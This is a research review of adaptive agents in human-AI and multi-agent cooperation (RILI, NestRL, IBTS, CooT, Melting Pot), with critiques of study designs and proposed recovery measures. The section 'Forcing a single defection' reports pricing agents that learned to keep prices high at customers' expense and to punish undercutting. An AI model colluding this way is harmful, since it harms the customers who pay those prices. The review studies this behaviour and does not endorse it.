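A robot doesn't know a new partner's α, the chance that the person switches when the robot insists. Suppose α is 50% for half of all people and 10% for the other half. The average is 30%, so the robot should insist in the first round. If the person doesn't switch, they are more likely to be in the 10% group, and the average falls to about 24%. With nine rounds left, 0.24 × 8 is just under 2, so the robot should give in.

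If another person takes over at that point, the robot should return to its first estimate of 30% and insist again. A robot that kept its old estimate would give in to someone who might have been willing to follow.

### Learning the rule behind the changes

The robot in this example knows both strategies and the payoffs. In *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), the robot has to discover its partner's strategies from its own movements and rewards. In Parekh and Losey's extended version, the partner follows one strategy in each round and may switch between rounds, according to a rule that may itself change.

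In tag, for example, the strategy is the player's hiding place on a circle, and the rule might be to move 45° clockwise each time. RILI learns to infer both in three steps:

1. A network compresses the robot's record of a round into ten numbers, z, which represent the partner's strategy. Another network must reconstruct the robot's rewards from z and the robot's own path. It can do this only if z contains the relevant information, such as where the player hid.
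2. A third network reads the last four values of z and produces ten more numbers, p, which represent the rule.
3. A fourth network predicts the next strategy from p, the latest z and the record of the latest round.

If the player hid at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the prediction should be 180°. The robot's policy takes the predicted strategy, the rule and the uncertainty of both as inputs. It learns from the total reward over many rounds, so it can learn to accept a lower reward now to steer the partner. One simulated player moved counter-clockwise if the robot ended the round outside the circle and clockwise if it ended inside. RILI learned to alternate between ending outside and inside, which kept the player near its starting point.

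Parekh and Losey compared RILI with two earlier methods, LILI and SILI, which assume that every partner follows the same rule. In three simulated tasks, the partner's rule had a 1% chance of changing after each round. RILI eventually earned about as much reward as an "Oracle" that was given the partner's strategy. LILI and SILI did little better than an agent that had no model of its partner and often just went to the middle of the circle.

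In another version of tag, each rule was a fixed step around the circle, and RILI was trained on about 300 such rules over 30,000 rounds. Parekh and Losey then froze its networks and had it play 1,000 rounds with each of the first five partners in turn. Its reward stayed close to the Oracle's, so it could adapt to a partner switch between rounds using only its context. These rules were easy to identify, though, because two hiding places are enough to reveal a fixed step.

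People who were surveyed suggested less convenient rules, such as moving to the point opposite the agent. All three methods did worse when first tested with these rules. RILI returned to near the Oracle's level over the next 1,000 rounds, but its networks were still being trained during that time.

RILI should also do worse when rules change more often, because it uses the three changes between the last four strategies to predict a fourth change. The table shows how often a single rule produces all four changes.

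| Chance of a new rule after each round | Average rounds under one rule | All four changes follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97% |
| 5% | 20 | 86% |
| 10% | 10 | 73% |
| 20% | 5 | 51% |

At 20%, about half of the predictions would be based on evidence from more than one rule. The agent could rely mainly on the latest change, but would then have less evidence for identifying a complicated rule.

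### Did RILI change what people did?

Parekh and Losey had 22 people play tag against both RILI and LILI, for a total of 15,000 rounds with each method. Both agents started untrained and kept learning as one person replaced another, without being told of the change. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI.

This study also measured people's strategies. The agent started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could reach players there more easily. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half more often against RILI than against LILI. RILI therefore influenced where people hid, but not necessarily the rules they followed. For example, someone who always runs from the agent's last position will hide in different places if the agent moves differently.

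Two other points call for caution. In early trials, everyone moved to the point opposite the agent, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more varied behaviour. The test statistics are also too extreme to come from 22 pairs of scores, so the significance tests seem to count rounds as independent observations. If so, they overstate how certain we can be that the result would hold for other people.

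In two other experiments, people and robots shared a task. In Parekh and colleagues' experiment, a robot passed blocks to a person, who decided how to stack them. In fewer than 35 rounds, the robot learned to get people to build the target tower. The person's strategy was the outcome being studied, so the experiment did measure whether it changed. When a partner follows unfamiliar rules, the method keeps the robot's policy fixed and retrains only the networks that model the partner, so the robot chooses among movements it has already learned.

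In Parekh and Losey's tower task, a robot arm tried to pick the same block as a person in each of 30 rounds. It had trained with simulated people who copied its last choice, avoided that choice or ignored the robot. With one participant who picked blocks in order, the robot always reached for the middle block when using LILI but matched every choice when using RILI. The researchers recorded each person's choices as well as the number of matches, so they could tell whether people changed their behaviour or the robot only predicted it.

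### Training with partners that wait

In tag, the agent could learn from thousands of rounds with people. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent with simulated partners that adapt, then tested it with people it had never played with.

In this version of Overcooked, a divider separates the two cooks, who have 40 steps per episode to prepare one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks must chop both ingredients and put them on a shared plate, which the cook on the right delivers. If they choose different recipes, they can't finish a salad. A round is five episodes with the same partner.

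The training has three levels. Level-0 partners are scripts that each make only one salad. Level-1 agents train with these scripts and have to work out which salad their partner is making. The final agent, at level 2, trains with ten level-1 agents whose network weights are fixed. These level-1 agents still change their behaviour during a round because they remember what their partner has done.

Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their scripted partner in 85.5% of episodes. Waiting works well with a script that always goes first, but two agents that wait for each other may run out of time. The level-2 agent learned to go first, and did so in 79.6% of episodes with unfamiliar level-1 partners. In 84% of those episodes, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe.

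Biswas and colleagues also trained several earlier designs two ways, with the scripts and with level-1 agents. The table shows the percentage of salads delivered with unfamiliar level-1 partners. Each design played with level-1 partners of its own kind, so the percentages are comparable within a row but not strictly comparable between rows.

| Agent design | Trained with scripts | Trained with adaptive partners |
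|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56 | 83 |
| Generalist | 53 | 87 |
| LIAM | 50 | 70 |
| LIAMX | 35 | 92 |
| LILI | 44 | 68 |
| NestRL | 63 | 82 |

All six designs improved, so the training partners seem to matter more than the architecture. The agents trained with scripts had delivered about 95% of salads with scripted partners, so a general inability to cook does not explain their lower scores here.

Training two adaptive agents together also exposes each to a changing partner. Agents that Biswas and colleagues trained this way delivered every salad with their own training partner but only 18.75% with new partners. Some failed together even when they had settled on the same recipe. Freezing each level before training the next avoids this problem.

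The simulated test still gives nested training an advantage, because the unfamiliar partners came from the same procedure as the training partners and had also learned to wait. People might behave differently.

### NestRL with people

Twenty-five people played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, which had trained with scripted partners. They delivered 79.6% of salads with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. These rates are close to the 82% and 56% in the simulated test, which is some evidence that the level-1 partners were a reasonable substitute for people.

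Within a round, the delivery rate rose from episode to episode with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE (p = 0.008 for the difference in trends). Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to its partner. It could also come from people learning to follow the agent, as the level-1 partners did, which may be easier when an agent chooses early and sticks to its choice. General practice at the game is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped with PACE too, and the order of the agents varied between participants.

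The study measured joint delivery and people's opinions of the agents, but not changes in people's strategies. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated NestRL's adaptation at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56. A person who has learned to follow an agent may still feel that the agent is cooperating, so these ratings don't show whether the agent, the person or both adapted.

Biswas and colleagues could answer this by applying their simulation measures to the human games. They could record who committed to a recipe first, who changed ingredients and whose recipe the team made in each episode. If either the person or the agent increasingly chose the other's first recipe, that partner was adapting.

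### Steering a team towards a better routine

An agent can also lead by guiding people towards a good division of work. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) presents a method for this called Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), which first trains five teams that work in different ways. Agents in these teams earn extra reward for actions, such as putting an onion within a teammate's reach, that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next four steps.

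A transformer then learns to recognise which of the five teams produced the last 20 steps of play. If p(m) is the probability it gives to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σₘ p(m) S(m)

The final agent earns a bonus in proportion to any rise in Q over the next ten steps. Suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 1 and 0.4. If the current play resembles both equally, Q is 0.7. If the probability that it resembles the better team then rises to 80%, Q rises to 0.88 and the agent gets a bonus.

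Sheng and Paleja tested IBTS in three Overcooked kitchens with 30 people. Ten people each played with one agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each with an agent as a third cook. The agent stayed the same throughout each 400-step game. They compared IBTS with MEP and GAMMA, two agents trained with varied partners, but left out TALENTS because it uses ready-made high-level actions.

The clearest differences were in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size.

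| Team and kitchen | MEP | GAMMA | IBTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and an agent, Pipeline | 217.0 | 173.7 | 251.4 |
| Two people and an agent, Forced Coordination | 435.1 | 423.0 | 479.1 |

The Pipeline kitchen requires a long chain of actions before the team earns anything, so extra guidance during training should help most there. But the researchers measured only team scores and questionnaire answers, so the results don't show whether the agent steered its partners or only did its own part better.

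Sheng and Paleja recorded 90 games with two people and an agent. They could calculate Q throughout those games to check whether it rose more with IBTS than with the other agents, and see which cook changed roles before each rise. This would test the proposed mechanism without another human study.

### When people cover for the agent

Suppose an agent in the earlier two-cook kitchen has learned only to serve soup. A flexible person who notices this will load the pot, and the team will deliver ten soups. An agent that can do both jobs would get the same score with that person. The difference between the two agents wouldn't show in the joint score until each was paired with someone who only serves.

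Biswas and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations with ProAgent, a planner that uses a large language model, here GPT-6.1. ProAgent delivered 89% of the salads with level-1 partners that could make every salad, but 33% in a larger kitchen with six recipes, where each level-1 partner could make only two. In the first kitchen, the planner didn't need to discover what its partner could do, because the partner could follow whatever it chose. The larger kitchen was also harder in other ways, but difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because ProAgent delivered every salad there with scripted partners.

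NestRL, trained for the larger kitchen, delivered 77% of the salads. It usually picked up one ingredient and waited to see how its partner reacted. The partner could use this first ingredient in 87% of episodes, although a random choice would be right only a third of the time. An agent that guessed in the first episode of a round and remembered the answer for the other four would also be right about 87% of the time. If NestRL works this way, replacing its partner mid-round with one that has different abilities could mislead it. When its first ingredient was wrong, NestRL switched to a suitable one in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of those switches led to a delivered salad.

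A human study's design can make it easier for people to compensate for the agent. Sheng and Paleja's game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so people had time to work out what the agent was doing. Biswas and colleagues' game ran in real time, but they had told participants that agents might prefer different recipes. They also paid a bonus only for rounds in which the team delivered all five salads, which gave people a good reason to yield to the agent.

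Some evidence suggests that NestRL's higher score didn't come from people working harder. Participants rated their effort at 5.60 out of 7 with NestRL and 6.78 with PACE, and they felt less rushed with NestRL. These ratings make it less likely that participants were constantly correcting NestRL's mistakes, but they may still have followed its lead, since following a predictable cook takes little effort.

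Sheng and Paleja asked people in a questionnaire whether they had to "carry the weight" for the team, which is close to a direct question about compensation. But they report only ratings averaged over several questions, so we can't tell how people answered this one.

To test whether people are compensating for the agent, a study could ask some participants to keep to one recipe or job and leave others free to change. An adaptive agent should do well with both groups if both choose workable strategies. If an agent's score falls sharply when people can't change, their flexibility probably accounted for much of the original result.

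Replacing the person would reveal the same weakness. Suppose an agent never adapts, and each new person needs three failed episodes to learn its habits before the team succeeds every time. If one person stays for 20 episodes, the team succeeds in 17 of them, or 85%. If a new person arrives every five episodes, the team succeeds in only 40%. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the success rate is lower in the second because each new person has to learn the agent's habits from scratch.

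## Measuring the loss and recovery of cooperation after a switch

A team's average success rate doesn't measure how far reward fell after a switch, how quickly it recovered, or how much of the loss an informed agent could have avoided. Each needs its own measure, and two agents can rank differently from one measure to another.

### Five measures

Let rₜ be the agent's reward in episode t after the switch, and let nₜ be its reward in the same episode of a run without a switch. A is the agent's average reward per episode before the switch, and B is what a best response to the new partner earns per episode. If the switch happens within an episode, t can count short blocks of steps instead.

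- Depth of the drop: A − min rₜ
- Recovery time: the first t at which rₜ ≥ cB, where c is a share chosen in advance
- Retained return: Σ rₜ / Σ nₜ
- Cumulative loss: Σ (B − rₜ)
- Final level: the average of the last few rₜ

The rewards in the next table are invented. Two Overcooked agents each earn 100 points an episode with an old partner and would keep doing so without a switch. The new partner is slower, so even a best response to it earns only 80.

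| Episode after the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Agent B** | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 100 | 60 | B |
| Recovery time (c = 1) | 6 episodes | Never | A |
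| Retained return | 52% | 58% | B |
| Cumulative loss | 280 | 220 | B |
| Final level (last three episodes) | 80 | 60 | A |

Agent A fails at first but learns to work with the new partner, while Agent B has a routine that works fairly well with anyone. Agent A's total points equal Agent B's after 13 episodes and are higher from then on, so Agent B is the better choice if partners stay for ten episodes.

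The ranking by recovery time depends on the threshold. With c = 0.75, Agent B recovers in episode 2 and Agent A in episode 5. A single lucky episode can also look like recovery. If an agent that hasn't adapted has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold in each episode, it has a 74% chance of doing so at least once in six episodes. Averaging over several episodes or runs reduces this risk.

Part of the drop here is unavoidable, because even the best response to the new partner scores 20 points less per episode, retaining only 80% of the earlier score. Only the cumulative loss excludes this unavoidable part. But researchers have to estimate B, the best response's score, by training an agent with the new partner. If that agent falls short of the best response, the estimated loss will be too small.

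Retained return also depends on how much of the measured period comes before the switch. Including the ten episodes before the switch raises Agent A's share from 52% to 76%. The shares given earlier for PACE and Fastap cover whole runs, so they aren't comparable with a figure that covers only the period after a switch.

### CooT's recovery between episodes

CooT, the transformer agent that Wang and colleagues built for Overcooked, uses its last five episodes with a partner to predict the next action that a best-response agent for that partner would take. It learned this from recorded games of 36 best-response agents, each trained with a different partner.

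With unfamiliar partners that didn't change, CooT averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens. HSP, which trains one recurrent policy with a varied population of partners, averaged 56.2. CooT earned 57% of the score achieved by the best response to each partner, and HSP earned 44%.

Wang and colleagues let CooT play a few episodes in the Coordination Ring kitchen with one partner, then replaced that partner with another. The partners had one of three styles, set by their rewards in training. The Active partner lost reward for staying on the same tile, the Still partner gained reward for it, and the Dish-averse partner received a large penalty for taking dishes from the dispenser. CooT counted as recovered once it earned as much reward with the new partner as it does when there is no switch. The table shows how many episodes this took.

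| Old partner | New partner: Active | New partner: Still | New partner: Dish-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | – | 6 | 6 |
| **Still** | 5 | – | 2 |
| **Dish-averse** | 2 | 1 | – |

CooT never needed more than six episodes to recover, and the average was 3.67. But recovery was measured against CooT's own usual return, which was 47% of the best response's return in the main test in this kitchen. An agent can therefore recover by this definition and still miss about half of the available reward.

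When the Still partner replaced the Dish-averse one, CooT reached its usual return in the first episode, before it had stored any record of the new partner. This was the shortest recovery, but the return may never have dropped, presumably because CooT's response to the old partner suited the new one about as well. Wang and colleagues report only recovery times, not the size of any drop, so their results can't confirm this.

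The longest recoveries took about as long as records of the old partner stay in CooT's context. Each finished episode pushes out the oldest one, so by the start of the sixth episode nothing about the old partner remains. In the three slowest cases, CooT may have been unable to recover until those records were gone. Another of the researchers' experiments fits this explanation. A version of CooT trained on histories cut into blocks of 20 steps and put in random order performed as well as the original. This suggests that CooT may make little use of which records are newest, though the partners in that experiment didn't change.

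Wang and colleagues also tried different context lengths. Lengthening the history raised the score up to five episodes and lowered it beyond that, even though each partner kept the same policy. They attribute the decline to partners behaving differently as CooT adapts to them, which makes the earliest episodes out of date.

A comparison with HSP would have been useful. With unchanging partners in this kitchen, HSP averaged 41.1 points and CooT 38.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. If HSP starts every episode with an empty memory, as recurrent agents commonly do, memories of the old partner can't mislead it after a switch between episodes, and its recovery time would be one episode. CooT's memory of earlier episodes would then have no clear benefit in this kitchen before a switch and would be a disadvantage afterward.

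None of this measures recovery within an episode. CooT adds an episode to its context only after the episode ends. If a partner changed at step 200 of 400, the stored context would describe only the old partner for the remaining 200 steps. CooT could react only to the current state and a short run of recent states. The episode it stored afterward would contain both partners' behavior. In the actual test, each new partner also started in a clean kitchen.

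### Swapping agents on a power grid

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, replaced members of a team halfway through a run of many episodes. Five agents trained with PPO controlled buildings on the same electricity supply. They had to keep the voltage within a limit, and all five shared the penalty if they failed.

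The researchers ran each test twice with the same random seeds, once with the swap and once without. They then used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how two groups change over time:

effect = (after − before, with the swap) − (after − before, without it)

In a simulator without other sources of chance, using the same seeds makes both runs identical until the swap. The two "before" terms then cancel, leaving the difference in reward after the swap. Fujimoto and colleagues plot this difference for each episode along with its running total, and they recommend ranking algorithms by the total at the end of the experiment. After 10 episodes, the invented agents have totals of −480 for Agent A and −420 for Agent B. After 20 episodes, the totals are −680 and −820, so the ranking depends on when the experiment stops.

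Some replacements came from a second team, which had trained separately and scored about as well as the first. Replacing one or two agents with agents from the second team had little effect, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Replacing a single agent with an untrained one reduced it even more. The sizes of these effects appear only in plots.

The untrained agent shows how much harm one incompetent member can do, perhaps because all the agents are penalized for its voltage violations. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the loss with three trained outsiders, since they did well in their own team. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a team copes with losing a minority of its members but not a majority. However, teams with two or three outsiders both have three members from one group and two from the other. If the groups are equally good and all five positions are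 alike, the two mixtures should do about equally well. The third replacement may have happened to fit badly, and a test with only one outside team can't rule that out.

The experiment measures the loss of cooperation but not its recovery. The agents' networks had no memory and had finished training, so no agent on the team could adapt to the newcomers.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured whole episodes, arguing that choosing when to intervene within an episode requires knowledge of the particular environment. The paired runs would also work within an episode if the simulator can save its state at the moment of the switch. Researchers would have to average over many pairs, because a small change can delay a delivery by many steps.

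### Forcing a single defection

Economists have tested learned cooperation by making one agent break it once. They let two Q-learning agents set prices until their policies settle, force one to undercut the other, and record how both behave afterward. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, at customers' expense. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) both found that average prices drop after the deviation and then gradually rise again. The drop is the punishment for undercutting, and the agents return to cooperation as prices recover.

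The same test distinguishes strategies that look identical while both players cooperate. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma use the same strategy, and an experimenter forces one of them to defect in round 10. Grim trigger here means defecting whenever either player defected in the previous round.

| Both players' strategy | Round 11 | Round 12 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Cooperation |
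| Pavlov | Both defect | Both cooperate | Cooperation |
| Tit-for-tat | Only the other player defects | Only the forced player defects | The two take turns defecting |
| Grim trigger | Both defect | Both defect | Mutual defection |

Only Pavlov shows both a punishment and a return to steady cooperation. The test still needs a run without the forced defection, because another strategy can appear to punish defection when it doesn't. Kasberger and colleagues found this strategy, win-shift-lose-shift, among Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates only after both players have defected, so two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one defects in a round when both would have cooperated, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after, as Pavlov players would. But they would have made the same moves in those two rounds without the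 deviation, so the apparent punishment doesn't reduce the deviating player's payoff.

The result of the test also depends on whether agents change partners during training. Kasberger and colleagues found that agents hardly ever learned grim trigger when the same two trained together throughout. When the researchers instead formed new pairs from a larger group after each repeated game, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Changing partners between games thus made the agents' cooperation easier to break, because one forced defection would end it for good under grim trigger.

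All these agents store their values in tables, and those in the prisoner's dilemma remember at most three rounds. With a memory of one round, an agent has only four situations to learn, and it forgets the forced defection as soon as the next round is over. A deep network with a long context might react to the same defection for hundreds of steps, or the defection might put it in a situation it never met in training. Kasberger and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hettich in which pricing agents with neural networks reached outcomes similar to those of agents with tables.

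To test how an agent responds to a partner switch, an experimenter could force the partner to keep defecting and count the rounds before the agent stops cooperating. A single forced defection is not a switch, because the partner returns to its old policy in the next round.

### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes Melting Pot, a set of more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios for agents that have to deal with strangers. Researchers may train their agents in a game however they like, but the agents don't meet the background population, a set of prepared partners, until the test. The trained agents outnumber these strangers in resident mode and are outnumbered in visitor mode, where they often have to recognise and follow the strangers' conventions.

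The score is the trained agents' average return, scaled so that 0 is usually the return of an agent that moves at random and 1 is that of an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. The exploiter only roughly approximates an informed agent, and in some scenarios it did no better than random moves. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

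Most scenarios change the partner only between training and testing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. In a two-player mining game from Melting Pot, the paper's agent averaged 213.5 points with three prepared partners it hadn't trained with, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two rival methods.

Some of Melting Pot's scripted partners do change during an episode. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) lists a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates for a while and then switches to defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose one of two composers. If they agree, the player whose favourite was chosen earns 3 points and the other earns 2. If they disagree, neither earns anything. For this game, Agapiou and colleagues include one partner that changes its choice after every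 meeting and another that changes after every three. Trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode, so the second partner changes about 16 times or more.

Agapiou and colleagues plot the scores for each scenario over the course of training but don't list the numbers. Each score also covers a whole episode, so it combines rewards from before and after a change and can't show how long recovery took.

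A high score may not even require the agent to notice the switch. Suppose the partner cooperates for the first 25 of 50 meetings and then defects for the rest, whatever the agent does. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always defects earns 150 points, while one that cooperates until the switch and defects from then on earns only 100.

The partner that changes composers every three meetings makes a better test. The table shows the average points per meeting for a Bach fan.

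| Agent's behaviour | Partner changes after every meeting | Partner changes after every three |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses Bach | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Copies the partner's last choice | 0 | 1.67 |
| Predicts every change | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Other partners change their behavior because of what someone did to them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a group of players that cooperate until anyone defects on one of them. That player then defects against everyone, which soon leads the others to do the same. Like tit-for-tat players, they follow one policy throughout. But a trained agent that has always cooperated sees its partners start defecting through no fault of its own, and to the agent the change looks the same as a partner switch.

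### Controls that separate the causes

A drop in reward after a switch can have several causes at once. Each of the following runs either removes one of these causes or changes only that cause.

| Control | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same run without a switch | The switch as a whole, apart from any decline that would have happened anyway |
| A switch to an identical copy of the old partner, with an empty memory | The new partner's lack of history with the agent |
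| A switch at which the agent's context is cleared | Old evidence in the agent's memory |
| A new partner as skilled as the old one | A clash of habits, apart from weaker play |
| Switches at different times | The amount of evidence about the old partner |
| The agent and the new partner starting afresh from the state the old pair left | The inherited state, when compared with a normal start |

Experimenters can check their switching procedure by replacing the partner with a copy that has the same policy and memory. This should change nothing, so any drop in reward points to a fault in how they carry out the switch.

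Clearing the agent's context can do harm as well as good, because the agent loses what it remembers about the unfinished game and may never have had an empty memory halfway through an episode during training. Clearing the context in a run without a switch measures this harm.

Researchers can match partners for skill by comparing how well each scores when paired with its own best response. The power-grid experiment comes close to this, since its two teams scored about the same.

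A later switch gives the agent more time with the old partner and less with the new one. To keep the time with the new partner equal, the experimenter can switch at steps 50, 100 and 200, for example, and always measure the 200 steps that follow. The state of the game may still differ between those switch times, so the experimenter also needs the new pair's score from each inherited state.

The next table combines some of these controls, using invented numbers. Every run starts from the same saved state midway through a game of Overcooked and lasts 200 steps.

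| Run | Points | Reason for the loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the old partner | 100 | – |
| A best response and the new partner | 80 | A weaker partner, or a state that suits the new pair less well |
| The agent with a cleared context and the new partner | 50 | The agent has to identify the partner, or has no good response to it |
| The agent with its old context and the new partner | 20 | Old evidence |

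The agent loses 80 points in total, and even an informed agent would lose 20 of them. Old evidence accounts for 30 of the remaining 60, assuming that clearing the context does no harm itself. If the new partner is as skilled as the old one, the unavoidable 20-point loss comes from the inherited state.

For the second row, the best response has to train from states that other pairs left behind as well as from normal starts. Otherwise it may handle the half-finished kitchen badly, and some of the agent's avoidable loss would appear unavoidable.
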